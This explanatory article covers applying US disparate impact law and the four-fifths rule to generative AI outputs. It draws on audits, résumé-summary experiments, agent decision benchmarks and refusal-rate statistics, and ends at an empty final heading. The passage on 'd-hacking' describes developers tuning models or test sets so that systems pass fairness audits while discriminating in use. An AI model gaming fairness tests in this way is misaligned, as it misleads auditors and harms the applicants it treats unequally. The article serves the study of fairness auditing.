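# Applying Disparate Impact Tests to the Outputs of Generative AI Models

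## Disparate impact law and generative model audits

Disparate impact is a theory of liability in United States discrimination law that covers practices that appear neutral but do unjustified harm to a protected group, such as a race or sex, even if no one intended the harm. Courts first developed the theory in hiring cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on discrimination at work. Housing and credit law also have versions of it. The more familiar theory, disparate treatment, covers treating a person worse because of a protected trait.

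Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images or other content in response to a prompt. Some of that content is now used in decisions about people, and researchers, companies and regulators want to know whether it favours one group over another. The usual way to find out is an audit, in which an auditor gives the model chosen inputs and compares the outputs across groups. To decide when a difference counts, many auditors use a standard from disparate impact law. It isn't obvious how to apply the legal tests to generative models, because the tests start from a list of who passed and who failed, such as the results of a hiring exam. A model doesn't produce such a list when it writes a paragraph about an applicant or draws a picture of no particular person.

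### Griggs v. Duke Power

The founding case of disparate impact law, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), concerned a power plant in Draper, North Carolina. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, the plant had 95 employees, 14 of them Black, and five departments. Until Title VII took effect on July 2, 1965, Duke Power gave Black workers jobs only in the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four. This was disparate treatment, and it was evident without statistics.

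In 1965 the company dropped the racial restriction and began requiring a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. It had required one for most jobs outside Labor since 1955. On the day the statute took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work outside Labor. That September it began letting existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test. The passing scores were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

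None of these rules mentioned race, and the lower courts found that the company applied them equally to white and Black workers, but their effects differed greatly by race. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. For the tests, the Court cited a finding by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, that a battery including the same two tests had passed 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates in another case. Neither pair of figures describes the applicants at the Draper plant, so from the start, disparate impact analysis required someone to decide which population to count.

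The court of appeals had ruled for the company because it found no discriminatory purpose. The company's payment of two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school gave that finding some support. The Supreme Court did not dispute the finding but reversed, holding that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

The company lost because its requirements produced a disparity and it could not connect either one to the work. It had adopted both without any meaningful study, on the general belief that they would improve the workforce. White employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to perform well and win promotions without a diploma. The Court stated that Congress did not guarantee anybody a job or require employers to prefer less qualified people. An employer could keep a test, however unequal its results,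 if it measured "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

A modern disparate impact claim has three steps, which the Supreme Court summarised in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). First, the plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can then argue business necessity, meaning that the practice is related to the job and the business needs it. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity. Most of what auditors borrow comes from the first step only, including the four-fifths rule for comparing selection rates (the share of each group that gets the favourable outcome).

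The federal government has turned against disparate impact liability. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced an order to end it in various contexts, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), called the EEOC's established reading of the statute unconstitutional. Neither document changes the statute's text.

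### Why the theory appeals to people who study AI

Disparate treatment cases usually depend on why someone acted, and with an AI system it is hard to say who acted. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, lists the candidates: the many people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who chose that data and built and tested the system, and the users, who sometimes apply it in ways no developer foresaw. Outcomes are much easier to observe. The chapter surveys 75 proposed or enacted federal and state bills on AI and discrimination and finds that more than 80% regulate system outputs.

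A disparity can also arise without ill will. In *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights gives the example of a recruiting algorithm that Amazon trained on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce. The system learned to favour men's résumés and mark down women's. The Leadership Conference is an advocacy coalition arguing for the doctrine, but the mechanism it describes is not controversial.

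Disparate treatment remains relevant. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, note that lawyers often take it to mean that algorithms should not use race or sex as a direct input. That rule is workable for a model with a fixed list of variables, but much less so for one that takes in a whole résumé, including the applicant's name and perhaps the name of a women's college.

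### Lawsuits look back, audits look ahead

A lawsuit starts with someone who says a practice has already harmed them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's screening platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived within an hour. Mobley sued for both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Leadership Conference reports that in July 2024 the judge dismissed the disparate treatment claim for lack of signs of intent but let the disparate impact claims go ahead.

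An audit does not require an injured person or end in a court judgment. The online lender Upstart, which uses AI to decide on student loans, appointed a civil rights law firm as independent monitor after an advocacy group accused it of racial discrimination. The monitor found that the lending model used no proxies for race but approved Black applicants at lower rates, and it identified changes that would narrow the gap. Upstart adopted the monitor's advice on how to test for disparities but declined to change the model, saying the changes would make its predictions less accurate. The monitor thought the loss of accuracy was too small to matter in practice. Because this was an audit and not a lawsuit, the company resolved that disagreement instead of a judge.

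The most important difference for the statistics between a court's test and a developer's test before release is timing, a point Raghavan and Kim make in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. A court compares how groups of real applicants fared in decisions already made, while a developer has to guess who will apply. The developer can also change the model and run the test again, which no defendant in court can do. Raghavan and Kim describe this as ordinary practice among firms that build hiring tools. The firms run a set of tests that compare selection rates, remove the data attributes that contribute to any significant gap, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes.

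Firms call testing for equal selection rates a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination, and it may be. It also helps them avoid lawsuits, because a plaintiff must show a disparity before questioning whether the model measures anything relevant to the job. But a model that scores applicants at random would pass these tests and still be useless for hiring. The result also depends on the test data. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model with equal selection rates in New York City may not have them in Atlanta or Phoenix, and that a firm worried about one group can add more well-qualified members of that group to its test set, which shrinks the measured gap without changing the model.

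Generative models leave even more room for this. Zollo and colleagues use the term "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking, for cases where developers, perhaps without meaning to, settle on a test that makes a system look fair when it goes on to discriminate in use. They list several features of generative models that make it easier:

- Small changes in the test conditions can shift the results a good deal.
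- Auditors mostly test single prompts, while real users hold long conversations.
- Users can alter the model's settings after release, and its behaviour towards different groups may change with them.

Testing a model before deployment also has advantages. Raghavan and Kim stress that a developer often knows things a court cannot. For example, the developer of a model that predicts which applicants will stay in a job for two years can use past employees' records to check whether the predictions are equally accurate for each group. After deployment, nobody can run that check on the whole applicant pool, because rejected applicants never had the chance to stay or leave. An employer that buys access to a general-purpose model will usually have no such records. Raghavan and Kim also think that pressure to pass a test can push firms to look for models that are just as accurate with smaller disparities.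 Tuning a model to pass is therefore not deceptive in itself, but a ratio that a developer has tuned for is weaker evidence than the same ratio in a year of real hiring decisions.

A lawsuit can also lead a company to adjust its algorithm's results. In June 2022 the federal government sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms disproportionately showed ads for housing in majority-Black zip codes to Black users and ads for housing in majority-white zip codes to white users. According to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, Meta settled by agreeing to run a second algorithm on top of the first to rebalance who saw the ads.

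### One model, three kinds of output

An employer might pay for access to one generative model and use it for three tasks. The model ranks the résumés for a vacancy, and the top-ranked applicants get interviews. It also briefly summarizes each résumé for a manager, who reads the summaries before deciding whom to call. Finally, it generates an image for the employer's redesigned careers page from the prompt "a manager".

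The ranking is a decision output, a model output that selects, scores, ranks or acts on a person. These outputs are the easy case for disparate impact law. Zollo and colleagues say that if a language model screens résumés and decides who gets an interview, the doctrine applies much as it would to any other screening tool. A decision output need not be a number. In 2023 a renter and a housing nonprofit sued a property company over a chatbot that automatically turned away applicants who held government housing vouchers. They argued that this had a disparate impact by race because voucher holders are disproportionately Black, and the company settled. A score can still be a decision output when a human makes the final decision. In another case, the tenant-screening company SafeRent argued that it only supplied scores and left the final decision to landlords, but the Leadership Conference reports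 that a federal judge rejected that defence.

The résumé summary is advisory text, which a person or another system reads before deciding. The summaries don't select or reject anyone, so they have no selection rate. A selection rate can be calculated from the manager's choices, but it also reflects the manager's own judgment. Raghavan and Kim mention tools that write free-form text about candidates but exclude them from their analysis, saying only that tests of equal selection rates are ill-suited to detecting discrimination in such tools.

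The picture is open content, meaning a story, image or other output that is not linked to a decision about an identified person. It involved no applicants, and nobody lost a job directly because of it.

An output's category depends on its use. A paragraph about a job-seeker is advisory text when a manager reads it before choosing whom to interview, but the same paragraph is open content when a novelist asks for it as a character sketch. An auditor who has the model but does not know how an employer uses it cannot always tell which category an output belongs to.

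### Lost opportunities and unfair portrayals

AI fairness researchers distinguish allocative harm, the loss of an opportunity or resource such as a job, loan or flat, from representational harm, which comes from how an output portrays a group. Zollo and colleagues cite earlier work which found that image generators produced far fewer women when asked for occupations such as "doctor" or "lawyer". The complaint is about what these pictures, repeated in very large numbers, suggest doctors look like; no particular woman lost a place at medical school because of them.

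The harm in Griggs was allocative, because the rules kept workers out of better-paid jobs they wanted. Zollo and colleagues say that representational harm is harder to map onto traditional discrimination law, and the employer's picture illustrates why. Even if the model draws a man nearly every time, there are no applicants, so there are no selection rates to compare at the first step of a claim. The second step is also difficult, because it is unclear what it would mean for a drawing to be related to the job.

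Some of the three kinds of output can cause both harms. A summary that leaves out a woman's promotions may keep her from getting an interview, which is an allocative harm. One that calls her "supportive" where it would call a man "decisive" stereotypes her and may also keep her from getting the interview. The careers page could have an allocative effect too, if women conclude from it that the employer does not promote people like them and so never apply. The employer's selection rates would not show that effect, because they count only people who apply. The Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, already allow for a similar problem. Raghavan and Kim explain that, under the guidelines, applicants' pass rates may not capture the full effect of an employer's practices if the employer has discouraged women or minority candidates from applying.

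## What counts as an outcome

To calculate a selection rate, an auditor needs an outcome that people want and a list of people who either got it or didn't. Of the employer's three outputs in the previous section, the picture provides neither, the summaries provide only the list of people, and the ranking comes close to providing both.

Even the ranking needs a cutoff before an auditor can compare outcomes by group. If the employer interviews the top 20 of 200 applicants, each applicant either gets an interview or doesn't, and the auditor can count interviews by group. If it interviews the top 40, the same ranking will produce different interview rates and perhaps a different gap between groups.

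A developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know how its customers will use it. For that reason, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids prescribing fair outcomes for these models, such as selection rates that are at least 80% of each other. It instead recommends that companies disclose who uses their models and test for harm at three levels: the model's outputs, the decisions people make with those outputs, and the cumulative effect on society.

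One example is speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A transcript doesn't select or reject anyone, but an auditor can check it against what the speaker said and compare error rates across groups. If a court then relies on the transcript, the outcome that matters is the ruling. The effect of transcription errors on a ruling is much harder to measure, because a ruling has many other causes.

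### Whose group counts

In a hiring exam it is obvious whose race or sex matters, but with a chatbot there may be three possibilities. Suppose a manager named Ashley asks a model to compare two applicants and then to invent a difficult customer for a training exercise. An auditor could vary the applicants' names, vary Ashley's name, or look at the race and sex of the customers the model invents. These are separate audits, and a model could do well on one and badly on another.

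*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar division from research on search engines and recommendation systems, where a system can be unfair to the consumers who receive content, the subjects portrayed in it, or the producers who make it.

Producers sometimes have something like a selection rate. If a user asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, the model recommends some shops and not others, and the recommended ones may gain customers. But if the user asks how coffee beans are roasted, the model can answer with material from websites without sending anyone to them. The websites' rates are then equal, but only because none of them gets any visitors from the answer, and none has gained anything.

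Subjects are even harder to identify. Anthis and colleagues point out that the people in generated text and images often don't correspond to particular individuals, or even clearly to a particular race. Without a list of real people, an auditor can only choose a benchmark population and compare the mix of people in the output with it.

Disparate impact law mostly concerns the person a decision is about. That person is sometimes also the user, as with the renters whom the property company's chatbot turned away for holding housing vouchers. In the résumé example, the user and the applicant are different people, so a test that varies only the user's name would miss any bias against applicants.

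### Turning text into a number

When the output is text and there is no decision to count, auditors calculate a measure from the text itself. The choice of measure matters a great deal because each one ignores most of what a reader would notice.

The refusal rate is the closest equivalent to a selection rate, since the user either gets help or doesn't. But a refusal is only unfavourable if the request was legitimate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, separates how safely the model handles harmful requests from whether it refuses harmless ones. An auditor comparing groups would need to make the same distinction. Refusal rates also do not show whether a model that answers everyone gives some people worse answers.

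Sentiment scores come from a classifier that rates how positive the wording is. They are useful for letters of recommendation and summaries of people, where tone may influence the reader. But they don't measure whether the relevant facts are included, so a positive summary that omits an applicant's degree can score higher than a neutral one that mentions it.

Keyword counts are more specific. For a test involving social workers, described below, Zollo and colleagues counted words suggesting emotional intelligence, such as "empathetic", "supportive" and "nurturing", and words suggesting reliability, such as "punctual" and "loyal". The lists only make sense for that job. In a summary of an applicant for chief financial officer, "nurturing" might be the stereotype the auditor is looking for. A list also misses synonyms, and "patient", on the emotional intelligence list, could match a mention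 of hospital patients.

Length is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because more text may mean more information or more padding. It can also distort other measures. OpenAI warns that its HealthBench test, which scores health answers against a list of criteria, can give longer answers higher scores because they have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI therefore subtracts points for each 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol before this adjustment (58.4 to 55.6) but lower after it (56.5 to 57.0).

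It is not obvious that an auditor comparing groups should adjust for length. If a model writes longer summaries for white applicants and longer summaries impress managers, the extra length is part of the harm, and adjusting for it would hide that harm.

Toxicity scores, like rankings, require a cutoff. Zollo and colleagues had seven language models each write 1,000 hostile questions, put them to four chatbots with "women" as the target group, and ran the replies through a toxicity classifier. They counted a reply as toxic if any sentence in it scored at least 0.2. Across all seven sets of questions, Llama-3-8B appeared to be the most prone to toxic replies, but an auditor who had used only Mistral-7B's questions would have concluded that Llama-3-8B was the least biased of the four. In a follow-up with longer conversations, the researchers set the cutoff at 0.5. Both cutoffs are reasonable,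 but a bias score that depends on the cutoff and on which model wrote the questions is a weak basis for comparing chatbots.

Finally, an auditor can have another language model grade the text. This method is the most flexible because the auditor can describe the harm in ordinary words. However, Zollo and colleagues cite evidence that model graders can give too much weight to style and surface similarity with a reference answer, and miss deeper biases.

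### An experiment with résumé summaries

The résumé experiment by Zollo and colleagues shows what can go wrong when the measure has little to do with the eventual decision. They imagined an employer hiring social workers in the New York area. The employer wants a small language model to summarize each résumé in two or three sentences for a manager to read before deciding whom to interview.

The researchers had GPT-4o write 250 résumés without names, each based on randomly chosen characteristics, including age, education, personality, hobbies and pets, but not race, religion or language. They then made four copies of each résumé and gave each copy a name typical of white, Black, Asian or Hispanic people. The resulting 1,000 résumés formed 250 sets, and within each set only the name and matching email address differed.

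Five models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters summarized all 1,000. The researchers measured quality with ROUGE, a common score for how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in the summary being tested. A much larger model, Llama-3-70B, wrote the reference summaries. Each model did about equally well for all four groups, with ROUGE scores that differed by at most 0.02. Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so an employer who wanted good summaries and equal quality across groups would probably have chosen it.

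The researchers then simulated the manager by having Llama-3-70B read the summaries and score each candidate from 1 to 10, counting a score of 9 or more as an interview. With summaries by Llama-2-7B, white candidates got interviews at a rate about 5 percentage points higher than Black or Hispanic candidates, although the résumés were identical. With summaries by Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap between groups was under 2 percentage points.

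One pair of summaries by a third model, Qwen2-7B, shows how this can happen. The two résumés differed only in the name, which was "John Harris" on one and "Diego Hernandez" on the other.

| | John Harris | Diego Hernandez |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Length in characters | 1,009 | 733 |
| Emotional intelligence keywords | 1 | 0 |
| Reliability keywords | 0 | 0 |
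| Simulated decision | Interview | No interview |

Harris's summary described him as "compassionate" and named two of his past jobs. Hernandez's summary described similar work but left out the job titles, yet it scored higher on ROUGE.

The gap in interview rates might have come from worse summaries for some groups, or from the simulated manager reacting to the names in them. To separate these effects, the researchers had Llama-2-7B summarize the résumés without names and added the names afterwards, so the wording could not depend on them. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest interview rates fell from 5.2 percentage points to 2 (38.4% versus 36.4%), and the researchers concluded that most of the bias came from the summaries.

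That seems right, but the split is imprecise. With 250 candidates per group, 5.2 points is 13 people and 2 points is 5 people. The manager model's scores also vary from run to run at the setting used, so some of either gap could be chance.

The more serious limitation is that the manager was a language model. A human manager might skim the summaries, open the full résumé, or have stronger prejudices. Zollo and colleagues say they did not intend to simulate hiring faithfully. They wanted to show that equal scores on a standard quality measure can coexist with unequal decisions, and one example is enough to show that. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how large the gap would be in a real office.

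Llama-3-70B both wrote the reference summaries and played the manager, so ROUGE was measuring resemblance to the manager's own way of summarizing. Even so, the ROUGE scores did not reveal whom the manager would favour.

The researchers suggest using several measures chosen for the task. When they compared the models on group differences in sentiment, length and the two sets of keywords, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B did badly and Gemma-2-2B did well, which matched the gaps in interviews. An employer with those results might have identified Gemma-2-2B as a less discriminatory alternative, though its ROUGE score was slightly lower. But the comparison covered only five models and one occupation, and the match might not hold for others.

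### When the model acts

If a model makes the decision itself, the auditor no longer has to simulate a manager. This is increasingly common because companies now use models as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of decision: advancing a job applicant, approving a loan and escalating a medical case. Each decision came with a score, such as a quality rating from 0 to 100 for applicants or one of five interest-rate tiers for borrowers.

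The profiles were synthetic, and each appeared in six versions with names that signalled a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions. Some prompts asked for an immediate decision, some asked the model to reason first or imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, and some let it request more information.

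The results cover 34 combinations of model, type of decision and instructions. The impact ratio fell below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80 in only one of them, where Sonnet made immediate hiring decisions. With 24 profiles and two runs of each, Sonnet advanced applicants with white male names in 24 of 48 decisions (50%) and applicants with Black female names in 31 of 48 (64.6%).

In four of the 34 combinations, all in hiring, the scores differed between groups more consistently than chance would explain. White male names had the lowest average in all four, but the differences were small, between 1.44 and 2.67 points out of 100. Morla and colleagues consider the direction of these differences the finding most likely to fail in a replication.

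Even when the models made decisions that could be counted, some outcomes barely varied, which made disparities hard to detect. Haiku approved 93.8% of the loan applications that the researchers had designed to be borderline, which left little room for a gap between groups. Llama approved 56% of the same applications, so its lending results are more informative.

In medicine, it was unclear which outcome was favourable. The researchers had labelled some cases as ones a model should clearly not escalate. A clinician who reviewed them objected to three of the labels, because triage ranks patients by priority and doesn't turn them away. The researchers accept that a yes-or-no decision was the wrong form for this task.

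Models often give different scores to the same input on different runs, so the researchers compared the spread between groups with this random variation. In an early draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six group scores by the difference between two runs on the same input. The ratio was about 2.4, which they read as a substantial disparity. But if random numbers follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest of six is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two, which accounted for nearly all of the apparent disparity. When they instead compared the six group scores with six scores that differed only by random variation, the typical spread between groups was slightly smaller than the random spread.

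The test also recorded whether the model asked for more information before deciding. This outcome matters because an employer that demands extra evidence from some groups treats them worse, even if it eventually hires them at the same rate. In hiring, Haiku asked for more information in 16.7% of cases with Black female names and 8.3% of cases with white female names, but the differences across the six groups were well within what chance would produce.

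The systems the researchers tested were agents only in a loose sense. Each decision was a single call to a model, the imagined debate took place within one response, and no tools ran. When a model requested more information, it received none and still produced a decision. The results therefore show how these models decide when prompted in different ways, but not whether bias builds up over a long task in which an agent searches, emails people and acts on what it finds.

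### What users receive

People also use agents for their own errands, where the relevant group is usually the user's. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views, with 20 characters per group. Each character chose between two options in an everyday situation, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The researchers found 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed by more than chance would explain. Because they searched for such situations and rewrote ones that at first showed no difference, the count doesn't measure how common they are.

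Both options in each situation were meant to be reasonable, so neither counts as the favourable outcome. In 20 of the cases, the choice was between a formal channel and an informal one, such as reserving a childcare place through an online portal or texting the provider. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. The data don't show which channel is better, so an auditor can't tell whether the agent serves Native American users better or worse.

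In the study, 500 Americans compared pairs of cases and chose which one more deserved a review for bias. They cared about high stakes, situations that many people face, and cases where every character in a group made the same choice. They cared less about the size of the disparity, which is what the four-fifths rule measures.

Their judgements were not a neutral standard either. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look too fearful, and another found it realistic.

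AI companies have measured something similar for ordinary chatbot conversations, which they call "first-person fairness", or fairness to the user. The study behind OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* varied users' names to suggest two genders and four races or ethnicities, across 66 tasks and six models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*, the overall quality of the answers was consistent across groups, but their content sometimes differed. Users with female names tended to get stories with more female main characters and more emotion. In one example, ChatGPT took "ECE" to mean early childhood education for a user named Ashley, and electrical and computer engineering for a user named Anthony.

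The "ECE" example shows why an average quality score isn't enough. Both answers could be excellent, and a grader who read only one would see nothing wrong. If Ashley is an engineering student, the answer is useless to her, but the auditor knows only her name and can't tell whether she was worse off.

OpenAI still ran a version of this test in 2026, described in the system card for GPT-5.6. The user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, receives a greeting, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." An older model, GPT-4o, rates the differences between the responses for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI reports that these ratings agreed with human ones. The result measures how much more often one gender gets a stereotyped answer. It isn't a selection rate, because users aren't applying for something that they are then granted or refused.

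The test uses more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI selected because they had produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary conversations, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in normal use. That estimate assumes that a new model is biased on roughly the same prompts as the old one and by the same multiple. If training has removed the bias from familiar requests but not from others, the estimate will be too low. The published measure also compares only male and female names, so it provides no evidence on whether GPT-5.6 treats users differently by race.

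## The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Once an auditor has a favourable outcome and a list of people, they can begin a disparate impact analysis by calculating the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by a comparison group's. Raghavan and Kim give the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.74. This practice fails the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, the Uniform Guidelines' term for disparate impact.

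If there are more than two groups, the federal rule compares each with the group that has the highest selection rate. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing by the white rate gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 for the last three groups. The Hispanic ratio is exactly four-fifths, so only the American Indian ratio is below the threshold.

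Under the four-fifths rule, a practice fails when the gap between two groups' selection rates is more than a fifth of the higher rate. A gap of 5 percentage points fails if the higher rate is 20% but passes if it is 40%. In the previous section's résumé experiment, the largest gap in simulated interview rates was 5.2 points. That gap would fail only if the most favoured group's interview rate was below 26%.

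### Where the rule came from

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to guidelines that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They found no official explanation for the number. According to one account of the drafters' discussions, some wanted 70%, others wanted 90%, and they settled on 80%. The drafters also wanted a test of statistical significance, but the consultants who had to enforce the guidelines had no practical way to run one. The guidelines therefore applied the ratio first, and a practice that passed it needed no further statistical test.

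In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies put the four-fifths rule into the Uniform Guidelines, whose withdrawal is now pending. Watkins and Chen report that the EEOC then had as many as 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to choose among them. In their questions and answers, the agencies describe the rule as a practical way to focus on serious discrepancies and say it is "not intended as a legal definition".

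An employer whose ratio fell below 0.80 had to validate its selection procedure by producing evidence that the procedure was related to the job. The agencies usually didn't ask other employers for this evidence. They looked at the whole hiring process first, and if that passed, they usually left its parts alone. A model that wrote worse résumé summaries for one group could therefore escape attention if a later interview stage offset the difference.

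Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.80 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.80 may not indicate adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting programme has made one group's applicants unlike its usual applicants.

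If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may also consider how the same procedure performed for another employer that used it in the same way and in similar circumstances. This could be useful for generative models, since thousands of employers can use the same one. But employers may give the same model different instructions, and then it is doubtful that they are using the same procedure.

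### The rule in court

A ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient to show disparate impact in court. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), Justice O'Connor wrote for a plurality of the Supreme Court that the four-fifths rule "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". The Court had never used a rigid mathematical formula, but it did require a disparity large enough to suggest that the challenged practice had caused it.

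Raghavan and Kim summarise how lower courts have ruled since. A ratio below 0.80 can be enough for the first step of a claim, but it often isn't when the sample is small, and a ratio above 0.80 doesn't automatically clear the employer. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), a technical document without the force of law, repeated the warning for AI hiring tools.

The rule's weaknesses are clearest in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a decision by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,835 tests on white officers and cadets. Employees who tested positive lost their jobs unless they agreed to rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension. The plaintiffs denied using cocaine and argued that the test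 gave false positives for hair types common among Black people, but the department disputed that the test had this flaw.

About 98.7% of the tests on Black employees and 99.7% of those on white employees were negative, which gives an impact ratio of 0.99. But the share of positive tests was 4.7 times as high for Black employees. The trial judge used the pass rates and ruled for the city. According to the lawyers Califano and Kappelman (2012), the judge rejected the failure rates because the EEOC's rule refers to selection, not exclusion.

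The First Circuit disagreed and held that the plaintiffs could rely on statistical significance without also showing that the disparity was large. It imagined a similar department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers that fires 90 Black officers and no white ones. Since 82% of the Black officers and 100% of the white officers keep their jobs, the policy passes the four-fifths rule.

If dismissals are counted instead, the policy would fail if the department fired a single Black officer and nobody else. The court also imagined a pay rise for 12 of the white officers and 3 of the Black officers. The rates are 1% and 0.6%, so the pay rise fails the four-fifths rule, although it affects far fewer people than the 90 dismissals and matters less to each of them.

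The plaintiffs had not yet won. The case went back to the trial court for the remaining two steps, business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives, as the First Circuit recounted in a later opinion. Critics of the ruling included Stenger (2015), whose *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston* favoured a requirement of practical significance.

### The rule in software

While courts were downplaying the rule, programmers were building it into software. Watkins and Chen describe how a 2015 computer science paper defined a metric called "disparate impact" as a ratio of 0.80 or less, and how free toolkits for testing AI systems then spread similar metrics. By February 2022, people had downloaded these toolkits more than 600,000 times. One toolkit described the threshold as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another applied it to false positive rates, which are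 not selection rates.

Watkins and Chen object that each step dropped something from the original. The metric covers any yes-or-no decision, while the guidelines concern employment decisions. In the guidelines, the four-fifths threshold describes evidence that agencies will "generally" accept, but the metric uses it as a definition. The metric also compares groups with the majority, which may not have the highest rate.

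Watkins and Chen acknowledge that the 2015 paper chose the threshold only for convenience of notation, and that it is hard to prove the paper caused the confusion that followed. But the confusion has lasted. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, still calls the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States".

Raghavan and Kim's objections are mostly statistical. The ratio ignores sample size, so an employer that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women has the same ratio, 0.67, as one that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. If the first employer hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would indicate adverse impact against men instead. Small audits of AI models have the same weakness. In Morla and colleagues' test of AI agents, one more favourable decision for a white male name would have raised Sonnet's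 ratio between white male and Black female names from 0.77, which fails the rule, to 0.81, which passes.

The ratio is also stricter when few people succeed. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, while the second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. Yet for every 1,000 Black applicants, the gap is 5 jobs at the first employer and 170 at the second.

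There is still a case for a simple threshold as a first screen, because it takes little work to apply and anyone with the counts can check the result. Raghavan and Kim point out that tests of selection rates don't need data on who would have done the job well, which often comes from managers' past judgements and may carry their biases. Even the First Circuit thought the rule could help employers that don't want to run a fuller analysis.

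A minimum gap size is also useful in AI audits, because an auditor can run a model so many times that even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. The four-fifths rule sets one, but it works badly for outcomes that nearly everyone receives, and generative models produce many of those.

### Answers and refusals

Suppose a chatbot fully answers 98% of legitimate requests from one group of users and 95% of those from another. The impact ratio is 95 divided by 98, or 0.97, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But if the auditor counts anything short of a full answer as a refusal, the refusal rates are 2% and 5%, so the second group's rate is 2.5 times as high.

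The chatbot was very unlikely to fail this test, because no ratio between groups' answer rates can be below 0.80 when every rate is above 80%. It answered 98% of the first group's requests, so it would have failed only if it had refused more than 21% of the second group's. A generally helpful chatbot will almost always pass the four-fifths rule when an auditor applies it to answer rates.

Counting refusals makes the test very sensitive instead. A chatbot that refuses 1 in 10,000 requests from one group and 2 in 10,000 from another has a refusal ratio of 2, though hardly anyone would notice the difference. The guidelines don't specify which rate to use here because they were written for hiring and promotion, where it is usually clear what it means to be selected.

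The result also depends on whether the auditor counts requests or people. Suppose each user of the first chatbot makes 20 requests, and each request has the same independent chance of a refusal. About 67% of users in the first group would have no refusals, compared with 36% in the second. The impact ratio is then 0.54, so the same chatbot now fails. Real refusals tend to cluster around certain topics, so the true figure would differ, but small gaps can still add up for people who use a model every day.

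### Other ways to measure the gap

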